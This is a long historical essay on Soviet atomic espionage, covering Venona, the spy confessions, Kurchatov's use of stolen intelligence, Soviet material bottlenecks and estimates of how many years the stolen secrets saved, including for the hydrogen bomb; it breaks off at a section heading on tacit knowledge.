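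The committee offered other theories, including the spies' lack of contact with the liberal arts. That theory explains very little, because it would also describe many physicists who never spied.

### Venona and the confessions

One early warning came from diplomacy. In February 1947, the New York Times reported that Bernard Baruch, who had led the American delegation in United Nations talks on atomic energy, believed the Soviets had obtained atomic secrets. Soviet delegates had used phrases and asked questions that seemed to depend on inside information. This suggested a leak but did not identify anyone.

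The spies' names came mainly from Venona, a U.S. Army codebreaking program that ran from 1943 to 1980. Soviet clerks used a codebook to turn the words of a cable into numbers, then added random digits from a pad to disguise them. This method is unbreakable if nobody uses a page of the pad twice, but Soviet printers had duplicated some pages. By comparing messages that shared a page, American analysts could slowly remove the added digits and reconstruct the codebook. They decrypted nearly 3,000 messages, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

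Many of the decrypts still had large gaps. One, of an August 1943 cable from New York to Moscow, begins with 75 code groups that analysts could not recover, even in the version the NSA (1974) reissued more than thirty years later. The cable mentions information about ENORMOUS, the Soviet name for the atomic project, from a source called QUANTUM, whom a footnote lists as unidentified.

Even a complete message identified the source only by a cover name, so investigators had to match the other details to a person. A few weeks after the Soviet test of August 1949, analysts decrypted a 1944 message about important scientific work on the bomb. The source had been at Columbia University and then at Los Alamos, and very few senior scientists fitted that description. The FBI settled on Fuchs and told the British. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 after several interviews with a British counterintelligence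 officer.

Fuchs did not know the real name of his courier, Gold. Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent on the case, recalled that the courier's description "seemed to fit about two million American men." The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History recounts that on 22 May 1950 Lamphere showed Fuchs a photograph of Gold, whom the FBI already suspected of industrial espionage, and Fuchs recognized him. Agents searching Gold's home had found a map of Santa Fe that he could not explain. Gold, who had been eager to please the Soviets, also confessed and was just as eager to please the FBI.

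In 1945 the KGB told Gold to see Greenglass in Albuquerque while he was in New Mexico to meet Fuchs. A courier should not know two agents at the same site, but the KGB apparently had nobody else to send. Gold had never properly learned Greenglass's name, but he remembered where the apartment was, and that led the FBI to Greenglass. Greenglass confessed within days and named Julius Rosenberg. Haynes believes there would never have been a Rosenberg case if the KGB had not sent Gold to both agents. Greenglass cooperated and received 15 years in prison. The Rosenbergs admitted nothing, and the United States executed both of them in June 1953.

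These cases depended on confessions because the government would not use Venona in court. Using it there would have revealed to the Soviet Union which of its messages the Americans could read. A suspect who kept quiet could therefore escape prosecution, as Hall did. When the FBI questioned him in the early 1950s, he refused to admit anything. Gold had never been his courier, so he could not testify against him. By then Hall seemed to have stopped spying, and the FBI dropped the matter.

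Protecting an informant, like keeping Venona secret, was an obstacle to prosecution. Venona's analysts never decrypted anything about Seborer's group. The FBI learned of him in 1955 from Jack Childs, an informant high in the American Communist Party, to whom Needleman had said, "Oscar was in New Mexico—you know what I mean." By then Seborer had left for the Soviet bloc, and prosecuting Needleman would have exposed Childs, who was part of one of the FBI's most valuable operations.

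Officials also sometimes settled for ending a suspect's access, as they did at Berkeley. During the war, the FBI saw Clarence Hiskey, a Manhattan Project chemist in Chicago, meeting a GRU officer. The Army called him up as a reserve officer and sent him to a remote post in Canada. Klehr and Haynes report in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* that he was never punished for spying.

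### The delay

The table counts the years from each spy's first known atomic espionage. Some of the starting dates are approximate.

| Spy | First espionage | Officials identified the spy | The public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn May | 1945 | 1945 (under 1 year) | 1946 (1 year) |
| Greenglass | 1944 | 1950 (6 years) | 1950 (6 years) |
| Fuchs | 1941 | 1949 (8 years) | 1950 (9 years) |
| Hall | 1944 | Early 1950s (at least 6 years) | 1995 (51 years) |
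| Seborer | By 1945 | 1955 (10 years) | 2019 (74 years) |
| Cairncross | 1941 | 1960s (about 20 years or more) | 1990 (49 years) |

When the Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, Western officials had identified only one of these six people, Nunn May. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with papers that exposed him. Codebreakers later found Fuchs, Gold's confession led to Greenglass, and an informant's conversation revealed Seborer.

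Officials long kept what they knew secret, which also allowed false stories to spread. In the early 1990s, memoirs by KGB officers described a Los Alamos spy called Perseus. According to Klehr and Haynes, Soviet and later Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and not yet publicly exposed.

The list of known spies is almost certainly incomplete. Several people who appear under cover names in the decrypted cables are still unidentified, including MAR, a physicist who moved to Hanford in October 1943. In the summer of 1944, a stranger walked into the Soviet consulate in New York, left a package of secret Manhattan Project documents and hurried out. Soviet intelligence wanted to recruit him but never found out who he was.

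## How the Soviet program checked and used stolen information

The first detailed reports on the atomic bomb reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, as the German army advanced on the city. According to The New York Review of Books, Soviet intelligence obtained a copy of the MAUD report, the British study that Briggs had filed away in Washington, along with a government panel's comments on it. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes another message, about a British government meeting. The people there had concluded that a bomb was possible within two years, and the chiefs of staff had decided to build a plant in England to produce it.

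Neither prediction came true. The first bomb took almost four years, and Britain built no such plant during the war. Sandor Rado, a Soviet source in Switzerland, reported that German atomic research was very active, but that research never got beyond the laboratory. All these reports may have been honest, since a plan that a spy describes accurately can still fail. Stalin had some reason to be cautious, but he went much further, believing that a bomb of such power was impossible and that the reports were meant to divert Soviet resources from the war.

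Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, was suspicious too. According to a KGB officer's letter, he suspected from the start that the enemy was luring the Soviet Union into enormous spending on "work which had no future." The letter is quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on the historian David Holloway's account of the Soviet program. The Independent reports that Beria once told an intelligence adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar."

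### The decision to restart uranium work

It is unclear when Beria raised atomic work with Stalin. Shamberg dates Beria's letter to 10 March 1942, but *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) cites a signed original dated 6 October 1942. It also cites an October 1941 memo in which Beria's staff recommended starting atomic work. If the March letter was only a draft, Beria waited a year to take that advice to Stalin.

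Scientists were also pressing for action. In April 1942, the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that a nuclear program was urgently needed. That spring, Abram Ioffe, director of the leading physics institute in Leningrad, and a government science official proposed a research center for nuclear weapons. On 28 September 1942, the State Defense Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and report by the following April on whether a bomb was possible. If Beria's letter really came a week later, the scientists probably influenced this order more than he did.

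The order produced very little at first. A progress report from February 1943, *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352* (Wilson Center Digital Archive), shows that equipment for separating uranium-235 was due on 1 January but existed only as a draft design. That month the government put Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old physicist, in charge of the research. He started with 20 kilograms of uranium, a gram of radium, two lathes, six tons of steel, 30,000 rubles and ten apartments, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of his laboratory.

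Kurchatov was also short of staff. In *Note of I.Kurchatov for M. Pervukhin, 'About Necessity to Demobilize V.M. Kelman'* (1943), he asked for the release of a talented physicist who was serving as a junior lieutenant in Uzbekistan. The professor who needed him had no assistants. A year later, the laboratory still employed only 74 people, 25 of them scientists. For most of the war, the Soviet Union therefore collected far more atomic information than it had the staff to use.

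### Kurchatov's evaluations

Kurchatov began reading the intelligence in the autumn of 1942. On 27 November he sent an analysis to Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, who was overseeing the project. He concluded that Soviet science had fallen behind and that the work needed to expand. He wrote further evaluations for Mikhail Pervukhin, who handled the project's daily business. In one, he wrote that the material gave "very important guidelines for our research" and made it possible to skip many laborious stages.

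He also worried that it might have been fabricated to mislead Soviet scientists. His evaluations therefore had to assess whether a report was plausible, what it would change if true, and what was missing from it.

In a note of 22 March 1943, handwritten in a single copy, Kurchatov reasoned, for example, that if plutonium behaved like uranium-235, a reactor could produce it and a bomb could use it. The Soviet Union had no plutonium to test this, so he asked that intelligence officers find out what American laboratories had learned about it, and meanwhile prepared to make some himself. His staff brought parts of an unfinished cyclotron, a particle accelerator, out of besieged Leningrad. It began operating in Moscow in September 1944 and produced the first traces of Soviet plutonium.

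By then the intelligence was arriving faster than one man could comfortably read it. In September 1944, Kurchatov, who was also running a laboratory, told Beria that he had spent the past month on a preliminary study of 3,000 new pages, or about 100 a day.

Kurchatov used the intelligence he had read to argue for more support. *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1944) contrasts an unprecedented concentration of scientific and engineering power abroad with a Soviet situation that "remains completely unsatisfactory." Raw materials and uranium separation were in the worst state. Beria took over responsibility for the uranium work that December, but the project stayed small. Soviet leaders did not hurry even after Fuchs reported that the Americans planned to test a bomb in July 1945.

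After the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin issued a decree on 20 August 1945 creating a Special Committee under Beria, with power over every ministry the project needed. "Ask for whatever you like," Stalin told Kurchatov. The decree also put Beria in charge of all atomic intelligence abroad. In September, the committee set up a bureau under the spymaster Pavel Sudoplatov to translate and process incoming documents.

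Soviet intelligence could now send a physicist abroad with a list of questions, and that autumn it sent one to Copenhagen to see Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had advised the Manhattan Project. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* describes a report to Stalin that contained the questions, Bohr's answers and Kurchatov's evaluation of them. Bohr told the visitor little that the United States had not already published.

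### Secrecy and repeated work

Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and the other physicists then did their own work on them. Shamberg writes that only Kurchatov, chief designer Yuli Khariton and a few others knew that the first Soviet bomb followed an American prototype. Khariton gave the other designers general instructions, and they had to find their own justification for each part. Some learned only in the 1990s that they had been following an American design.

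This was inefficient, but it gave Kurchatov an unusually good check. A physicist who had never seen the American figure could not unconsciously adjust his result to match it. Matching figures were probably both right, and where they differed, Kurchatov knew to look for a mistake or a deception.

The Soviets would have had to repeat much of the work even if they had not feared disinformation. Documents can contain honest errors, and a courier may pass on a half-remembered conversation. The Soviets also had to produce their own materials and measure how they behaved. Khariton and the physicist Yuri Smirnov, quoted by Shamberg, recalled that it took many experiments and calculations just to establish that the description of the American bomb was authentic. Kovalchuk and colleagues say that the intelligence would have been useless without such work. That is fair for the bomb design but too strong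 for simple facts, such as the news that a certain kind of reactor worked.

### The Smyth Report

The United States supplied one source that Soviet scientists could discuss openly. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Groves approved the publication partly to limit what others could say. He wanted more scientists named in it because he feared that people who felt overlooked might reveal secrets while claiming credit.

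According to Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, the censors left basic nuclear physics in the Smyth Report but removed implosion, metallurgy and much of the chemistry. The report gave Hanford only two paragraphs. Groves wanted to exclude metallurgical and chemical work that an ordinary scientist could hardly carry out without special materials.

The report still gave Soviet planners an outline of the whole project and showed which broad approaches had succeeded. They had it translated and printed about 30,000 copies so that engineers without access to intelligence could read it. They also studied what had been censored. The first version mentioned that a reactor's waste products can interfere with the chain reaction. A later edition left this out, and Soviet readers noticed the omission and concluded that the problem mattered.

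The report was much less useful than Fuchs's papers for the bomb itself. It was probably most useful for organizing the industrial program, because thousands of people could work from it, while only a handful could see what Fuchs had sent.

### Why RDS-1 was a copy

In April 1946, the government created a design bureau, KB-11, in the small town of Sarov, which it later fenced off and removed from maps. Khariton's team there had its own ideas but built the American implosion design first. "Our first atomic bomb was a replica of the American," he told a Russian newspaper in 1992. He thought any other choice would have been irresponsible, given the tension with the United States and the need for the first test to succeed.

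A failed test would have used up scarce plutonium without showing whether the design, the materials or the assembly was at fault. Because the design had already worked in New Mexico and over Nagasaki, the Soviet designers could at least rule it out as the cause.

Stalin and Beria also favored the American design because they did not fully trust their scientists. They could not judge a new design for themselves, but they knew that the American one had exploded. The physicist Peter Kapitsa complained to Stalin in November 1945 that Beria held the conductor's baton without understanding the score. Kapitsa offered to teach Beria physics, but the lessons never took place, and Kapitsa lost his seat on the Special Committee the next month.

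The scientists also had personal reasons to be careful. Veterans of the project told Khariton and Smirnov that Beria kept a list of who would receive which medal if the test succeeded. They said that if it failed, those due for the highest honor would be shot and the next group would get 25 years in prison. The story rests on overheard conversations, so the details may be wrong, but the scientists did fear punishment.

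In 1951 the Soviet Union tested an implosion bomb of its own design that weighed about half as much as RDS-1 and had about twice the yield. The test is good evidence that Khariton's team could do more than copy, but weaker evidence of what they could have done without the stolen design, because by then they had spent several years studying, building and testing the American version.

### What the spies could not supply

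The June 1946 plan called for experimental bombs by September 1947. But the Soviet Union had to build an industry before it could produce plutonium metal, and it did not make its first piece, weighing 8.7 grams, until April 1949.

The industry needed uranium first. Kurchatov's first reactor would take about 45 tons of pure uranium, but Soviet mining began in 1943 with a target of four tons of uranium salts a year. In the Pamir Mountains, workers brought ore down the paths on donkeys and sometimes camels, and by April 1945 the mines still had only 565 workers.

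The Soviet program got uranium from Germany, where a team that included Khariton found around 100 tons of uranium compounds in 1945. The Germans had seized some of this material in Belgium. For later supplies, the Soviet Union relied heavily on mines in Eastern Europe. Shamberg gives the following figures, in tons of uranium.

| Year | Main Soviet mining enterprise | Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|
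| 1947 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 |

The comparison is rough because the Soviet column counts processed uranium and the other counts metal contained in ore. Still, control of Eastern Europe clearly added more to the uranium supply than any spy could have.

Graphite was another bottleneck. Spies could tell Kurchatov that graphite worked in a reactor, but it had to be extremely pure, and the Moscow factory that made it had to change its process and replace all its equipment. The first reactor used about 400 tons. Kurchatov's team built and took apart four trial versions before the fifth sustained a chain reaction on 25 December 1946.

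Engineers had begun designing a much larger reactor, to make plutonium in quantity, before the small one ran. This saved time and was less risky because they knew that American reactors worked. That knowledge did not prevent breakdowns. The large reactor reached full power in June 1948, but the operators had to shut it down for major repairs in January 1949 and could not restart it until late March.

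About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, worked on building the plutonium complex in the Urals in 1947 and 1948. Carnegie Quarterly cites a 1950 CIA estimate of up to 460,000 people in the whole Soviet program. If that is roughly right, the program had several times as many workers as the Manhattan Project at its peak. The Soviet state could also take factories and experienced managers from the arms industry, and the head of wartime munitions production ran the new atomic ministry.

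German specialists helped with particular problems, but none took part in weapon design. About 200 came to the Soviet Union after the war, and by the end of 1948 there were around 300, including skilled workers. Shamberg says they accepted contracts, although people in a country under Soviet occupation had limited freedom to refuse. The most famous were Gustav Hertz, a Nobel Prize winner, and Manfred von Ardenne, who led institutes on the Black Sea coast that worked mainly on separating uranium-235.

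Since RDS-1 used plutonium, the separation work did little for the first bomb. The chemist Nikolaus Riehl contributed more directly by working on pure uranium metal at the factory that supplied Kurchatov's reactor, and the government made him a Hero of Socialist Labor. Soviet specialists, who had German uranium and experience to help them, later boasted that they had solved the uranium metal problem in six months, compared with 23 in the United States.

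### The dispute over credit

For decades the Soviet Union claimed that its scientists had received no help from intelligence. When Fuchs went to prison in 1950, its official news agency said that he was unknown to the Soviet government. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some retired intelligence officers, including Sudoplatov and Leonid Kvasnikov, who had worked on scientific espionage, said that the Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs owed most to stolen material.

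The claim that intelligence, not physics, produced the first Soviet bomb shocked the people who had built the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. *The Khariton version*, a 1993 article by Khariton and Smirnov, rejects it. Its companion piece, *Soviet scientists speak out*, reports a lecture in which the two pointed to Soviet nuclear research from before 1941. They also argued that documents are useless without professionals and an industry able to use them.

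Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service mostly sided with the physicists against its own veterans. In 1994 it called the role of intelligence important but "subsidiary." Vyacheslav Trubnikov, its first deputy head, told a news agency that nobody could simply look at an atomic bomb and copy it. But the service is not a very reliable source. According to The Moscow Times, it still maintained that no Manhattan Project scientist had cooperated with the KGB, although Fuchs and Hall had. Sudoplatov's claim that leading Western physicists had knowingly passed on secrets is no better supported. The director of the state archives thought the Bohr transcript confirmed it, but Bohr gave away little in that conversation, so the transcript doesn't show that he was a spy.

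Both the scientists and the retired intelligence officers had reputations to protect. Khariton is more believable because he made an embarrassing admission, that the bomb he was famous for designing was a copy. He and Smirnov also conceded that intelligence had helped lay the foundations of the Soviet atomic industry. Kurchatov had used stolen information to decide what to build, including the plutonium reactors, years before Khariton's team needed the details of the bomb, so the officers were right that espionage affected the program from its beginning. But in claiming to have fathered the bomb, they left out the mines, reactors and chemical plants. They also treated the hydrogen bomb as stolen, whereas Holloway concludes that Soviet scientists developed it independently.

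## How many years the stolen nuclear secrets saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, RDS-1, a little over four years after the first American test. Almost nobody disputes that it would eventually have built one without spies. Even the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which judged that Fuchs had done more damage than any other spy in history, accepted that the Soviets could have ended the American monopoly unaided. The dispute is over how much time espionage saved. Most estimates run from one to three years, though one historian doubts that it saved any.

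### The estimates and the reasoning behind them

*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (Wanganui Chronicle, 1950) reports an early estimate by Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up Soviet work on the bomb by between one and two years. Dean added that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it." This explains why Fuchs mattered so much, but the estimate of one to two years doesn't follow from it.

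In April 1951, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Nunn May and Greenglass had together saved the Soviet program at least 18 months. It reasoned that the Soviets could avoid many of the mistakes and false leads that the Americans had spent time and money on. The committee also judged that the American program would have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951 if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945.

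This comparison is weaker than it looks. The United States had uranium and industry that the Soviet Union lacked, so the same information might have saved the two countries different amounts of time. The committee was also estimating progress across the whole program, including the ability to stockpile bombs. Fuchs's papers on gaseous diffusion could have helped with stockpiling even though RDS-1 used plutonium.

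The same report gives a much larger estimate from William Laurence, a New York Times science writer who had covered the Manhattan Project from the inside. He thought Fuchs had saved the Soviets at least three years and possibly ten. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, records that in 1948 Laurence had expected a Soviet bomb around 1952. Someone who trusted that forecast would naturally blame spies when the bomb came sooner.

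But American forecasts are a poor guide to what would have happened without espionage. In September 1948, the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. General Groves, who had secretly bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium, told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviets would probably need closer to 20 years than 15 if they worked in complete secrecy. Groves made two mistakes that had nothing to do with espionage. Gordin argues that he was right about the obstacles but underestimated Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first. Uranium also turned out to be fairly common.

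*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes David Holloway's history of the Soviet program, which says that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. That implies that espionage saved two to three years. Holloway's main reason is the strength of Soviet physics and radiochemistry before the war. He gives an example in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). In 1941, Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium, not tons. The same finding had persuaded the British that a bomb was practical. The German invasion stopped the two men's work before they could publish.

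*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls Holloway's figure a subjective guess, but one that deserves some deference because he knows the program so well. That seems fair, since the prewar physics shows that the Soviets could have built a bomb alone, but not whether they would have done so by 1950 or 1952.

Ord reports that the historian Richard Rhodes also estimates that spying saved the Soviets two years. Rhodes thinks that without spies, they would have learned in August 1945, not March 1943, that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. The gap is 29 months, but Kurchatov's wartime laboratory had a very small staff and almost no uranium, so it could not do 29 months of useful work in that time. The early knowledge still helped, since Kovalchuk and colleagues date the start of work on the industrial plutonium reactor to the spring of 1945, some months before the Americans made the plutonium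 route public.

Kovalchuk and colleagues put the total saving from intelligence at about a year, but don't show how they reached that figure. They work at Kurchatov's old institute, which gives them some reason to favor a low one. They also say that building graphite reactors instead of heavy-water ones brought plutonium forward by a year. Khariton told Holloway that, according to Kurchatov, the uranium found in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. These savings can't simply be added together, because a program that receives its uranium a year early gains nothing if it then has to wait a year for graphite.

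Gordin is the most skeptical that espionage saved the Soviets time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, his book on the end of the American nuclear monopoly, he suggests that they spent so much effort checking what the spies sent that they may not have saved any time, though they "surely saved much uncertainty." In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, he estimated that the most useful espionage material came to about 1,000 pages and said that most of what the Soviets needed, such as the number of plants and the order of the processes, was publicly available.

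*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* objects that checking a design should be easier than inventing one. This is a persuasive reason to think the stolen secrets saved the designers work, but whether they finished the bomb sooner depends on what else they were waiting for.

### When a stolen design saves time

A bomb is ready at the later of two dates, the date when the design is ready (D) and the date when there is enough fissile material (M):

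bomb date = the later of D and M

A stolen design therefore saves time only if, without it, the design would have been ready after the material.

The Soviet Union had enough plutonium for RDS-1 by mid-1949, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues. Suppose, for illustration, that stolen information let Khariton's team finish the design by January 1948. The team would then have had to wait 18 months for plutonium, so the bomb would have been ready in mid-1949. The table compares this with four invented histories in which the Soviets had no spies.

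| Design ready without spies | Plutonium ready without spies | Bomb ready without spies | Time saved by spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1949 | Mid-1949 | Mid-1949 | None |
| Mid-1950 | Mid-1949 | Mid-1950 | 1 year |
| January 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1950 | 1 year |
| Mid-1950 | Mid-1951 | Mid-1951 | 2 years |

In the first history, espionage completes the design a year earlier but does not bring the bomb any sooner. In the third, the stolen design again saves no time, but information about reactors saves a year. In the last, the design alone would save no time and the reactor information alone would save one year, but together they save two. This is one reason it makes little sense to ask how many months each spy saved.

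There is good evidence that material was the bottleneck in the real program. Gordin says directly that uranium was. In August 1945, the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium, and it did not find the large deposits in its zone of Germany until 1946. The Atomic Heritage Foundation interview cites official figures showing that more than 600,000 people worked in the program in 1951, about half of them looking for or mining uranium. If the plutonium had arrived in time for the original target of 1947, the stolen design would have been worth more, because Soviet designers working alone would have had two fewer years to catch up.

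British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew the American design, but Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Britain put far less into its program, which supports the view that knowing the design did not by itself determine how soon a country tested a bomb.

Still, without spies, the Soviet bomb design might have been late as well. Fuchs and Hall both reported that the simple method, which fires one piece of fissile material into another, would not work with plutonium. The reason is that plutonium tends to split spontaneously, which the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview describes as totally new to the Soviets, who had no samples to test. Kurchatov received his first micrograms of plutonium from a Soviet research institute in December 1947. If his physicists had discovered the problem only then and taken two years to develop implosion, the design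 would have been ready around the start of 1950, and espionage would have saved about half a year. If they had taken three years, it would have saved about a year and a half.

The Soviets also had a fallback in a simple uranium bomb, which needs no implosion. Holloway says this would have been their first bomb if they had obtained highly enriched uranium earlier. They first got it in 1951, so even if they had failed at implosion for years, they might have had a bomb not long after that. This suggests that the implosion design saved them at most roughly two years. The saving could have been larger, because the first batch of enriched uranium may not have been enough for a weapon and Fuchs's papers may have helped the enrichment plants. But a government with no plutonium bomb in prospect would probably have pushed enrichment harder.

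*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that by showing the Soviets how to use plutonium, the spies also helped them get around Groves's attempt to corner the world's uranium. The low-grade ore available to the Soviets was good enough for making plutonium, but separating enough uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive.

The stolen secrets seem most likely to have saved the Soviet Union about one year, and possibly two. They would have saved three only if Soviet scientists working without them would have made serious mistakes about reactors as well as bombs, even though those scientists could read the Smyth Report from 1945. If the secrets saved no time at all, the scientists would have had to solve implosion just as soon on their own, with hardly any plutonium for experiments.

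Gordin's point about uncertainty is consistent with an average saving of about a year. Suppose that, without the spies, a Soviet design was equally likely to be ready when the plutonium was or two years later. The expected saving is then one year, though in half of the cases the spies would have saved no time. They removed the risk of the two-year delay, which Stalin had good reason to value because he was spending enormous sums on the project in a ruined country.

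### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms, and needs a fission bomb to set it off. In April 1946, Fuchs attended a secret conference at Los Alamos on Edward Teller's favored design, now known as the classical Super. A fission bomb would ignite one end of a cylinder of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the reaction would spread through the rest. Fuchs passed an account of this work to the Soviets in 1948.

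It was a bad design, and Hirsch and Mathews (1990) describe in *The H-Bomb* how its flaws were found. In 1950, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated that igniting the deuterium would take far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. Tritium is another form of hydrogen, and making it took reactor time that could have been used to make plutonium. Ulam and the physicist Enrico Fermi then found that even if the fuel ignited, it would probably lose heat faster than it produced it, so the reaction would die out.

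The successful idea came in early 1951, when Fuchs was already in prison. Ulam proposed using one fission bomb to compress a separate charge, and Teller suggested that the bomb's radiation could do the compressing. The Americans tested a device based on this idea in November 1952.

Hans Bethe, Fuchs's former superior, concluded that Fuchs could not have helped the Soviets much. In a secret history written in May 1952, he argued that the calculations of 1950 had shown every important point of the 1946 program to be wrong, and that the Soviets must have run into the same failure if they had started from Fuchs's information. He told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that Americans could "only be happy" about the effort this would have wasted.

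Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, explain that Teller thought the old and new designs were closer than Bethe allowed. Fuchs and John von Neumann had worked on a hydrogen bomb design that used a version of compression by radiation. Teller and Bethe both had a political stake in whether Fuchs had given away something valuable. If he had, the Soviets might be ahead, and those who had resisted Teller's program, including Oppenheimer, had squandered the American lead. But Oppenheimer had been right to resist the design if it was a dead end.

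Soviet records mostly support Bethe. After Fuchs's 1948 report, the Soviet government set up two groups to study the hydrogen bomb. Zeldovich's group received the stolen material. The other group, which was led by the physicist Igor Tamm and included Andrei Sakharov, did not. Sakharov thought of the "layer cake," a bomb with alternating layers of fission and fusion fuel. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1953, with a yield about 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. Tamm's group clearly did not suffer for lack of the stolen papers, although the comparison is imperfect because Sakharov was exceptionally gifted.

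Chemical explosives were too weak to compress the layer cake properly. Wellerstein and Geist trace the next step to a January 1954 memo by Zeldovich and Sakharov, which contains a sketch of a box with an atomic bomb at one end and what looks like a layer cake at the other. On this reading, the Soviet designers replaced the chemical explosives with a fission bomb and arrived at their own version of the Teller-Ulam idea. They tested it successfully on 22 November 1955.

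The best evidence that the Soviets had not stolen it is a letter to their leadership from earlier that month. The writers said they did not know whether the Americans had found the same principle, but thought it likely, judging by the size of American explosions. Kurchatov and Khariton, who both signed the letter, had known exactly where the design of RDS-1 came from, and would presumably also have known if spies had supplied the new principle.

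Teller's view has some support, because Fuchs gave the Soviets detailed accounts of his work with von Neumann, and they therefore had some version of radiation compression years before 1954. But Soviet designers did not make the successful combination until long afterward, and they apparently reached it by trying to improve the layer cake. The idea seems to have meant little to them before they faced the problem it solved.

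Bethe overestimated how hard the discovery would be to repeat. He thought the American invention had come from a series of accidents, and that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviets took a similar course. The Soviets made the discovery by a different route about three years after Teller and Ulam.

In 1990, Hirsch and Mathews proposed that the Soviets had instead learned the secret from fallout. Radioactive debris from the 1952 test contained unusual heavy atoms, from which a competent scientist could infer that the fuel had been strongly compressed. Bethe thought this explanation likely and said British scientists had learned the principle this way from Soviet debris. Hirsch and Mathews admitted they did not know whether the Soviets had done the same.

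Documents released since then count against it. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, Soviet officials were not even sure that the 1952 test had been thermonuclear. They collected debris from the American tests in spring 1954 but did not work out the design from it. Holloway thinks those tests triggered the Soviet breakthrough. They may have made the work more urgent, but they cannot have been the source of the idea, because the memo of January 1954 predates them.

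Published news seems to have spurred the Soviet hydrogen bomb program more than Fuchs's papers did. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with the bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria was busy with the atomic bomb and did nothing. When President Truman announced at the end of January 1950 that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb, Beria asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within about a month.

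Hydrogen bomb espionage therefore probably saved the Soviets almost no time directly. But they needed a working fission bomb first, so if spies brought RDS-1 forward by a year, they may also have brought the hydrogen bomb forward, though nobody knows by how much.

### What a year or two was worth

The most dramatic claim concerns the Korean War, which began when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet nuclear test. If espionage saved the Soviets even one year, the test would otherwise have come in about August 1950, after the invasion began.

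*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, drawing on a book by John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, argues that without espionage the Korean War would have been substantially more likely to start later or not at all. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion in 1948 because he feared that the United States would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. The essay adds that its argument holds even if Gordin is right that the spies spared the Soviets only uncertainty, since they still removed the chance of a long delay in building the bomb.

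Stalin's attitude to the bomb makes the claim harder to accept. His military planners treated fission weapons as larger ordinary bombs that would not decide a war. He told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He also took the serious risk of blockading West Berlin in 1948, before he had a bomb.

This does not quite answer the argument, because Stalin could think little of the bomb himself and still expect Americans to be afraid of it. A bigger difficulty is that between 1948 and 1950 American troops left South Korea and the Communists won the civil war in China, which gave North Korea a powerful ally next door. Either change could have led Stalin to change his mind. He may also have counted on the Soviet bomb to keep the Americans out of the war, which it did not do, but it is hard to show that he would have refused again without it.

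Kovalchuk and colleagues claim that any delay in building the Soviet bomb would have been fatal, because American plans called for the atomic bombing of the Soviet Union in 1950. They treat a war plan as a decision to go to war. The United States had not attacked during its four years as the only nuclear power, and Stalin thought the next war would come in 20 or 30 years.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy worried that an earlier start on building bombs would let the Soviet Union launch a heavier atomic attack if war came. The earlier start was a military advantage, but for most of the 1950s the Soviet stockpile was perhaps a tenth the size of the American one, and the two countries never fought an atomic war.

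According to the Carnegie Council's record of Gordin's talk, the expected length of the American nuclear monopoly affected whether the United States should rely on atomic bombs or pay for a much more expensive conventional army. A Soviet test in 1951 would have given American planners more time to make that choice, although officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 might not have used the extra time.

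Theodore Hall thought the effect might have been good. After his exposure in 1995, he suggested that without the Soviet bomb the United States might have used atomic weapons against China in 1949 or the early 1950s. He called such talk "purely hypothetical," and it is at least as speculative as the argument about Korea. It also depends on whether Stalin's few early bombs restrained American leaders, who sent troops to Korea despite them.

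## Why blueprints are not enough: tacit knowledge and the ability to absorb

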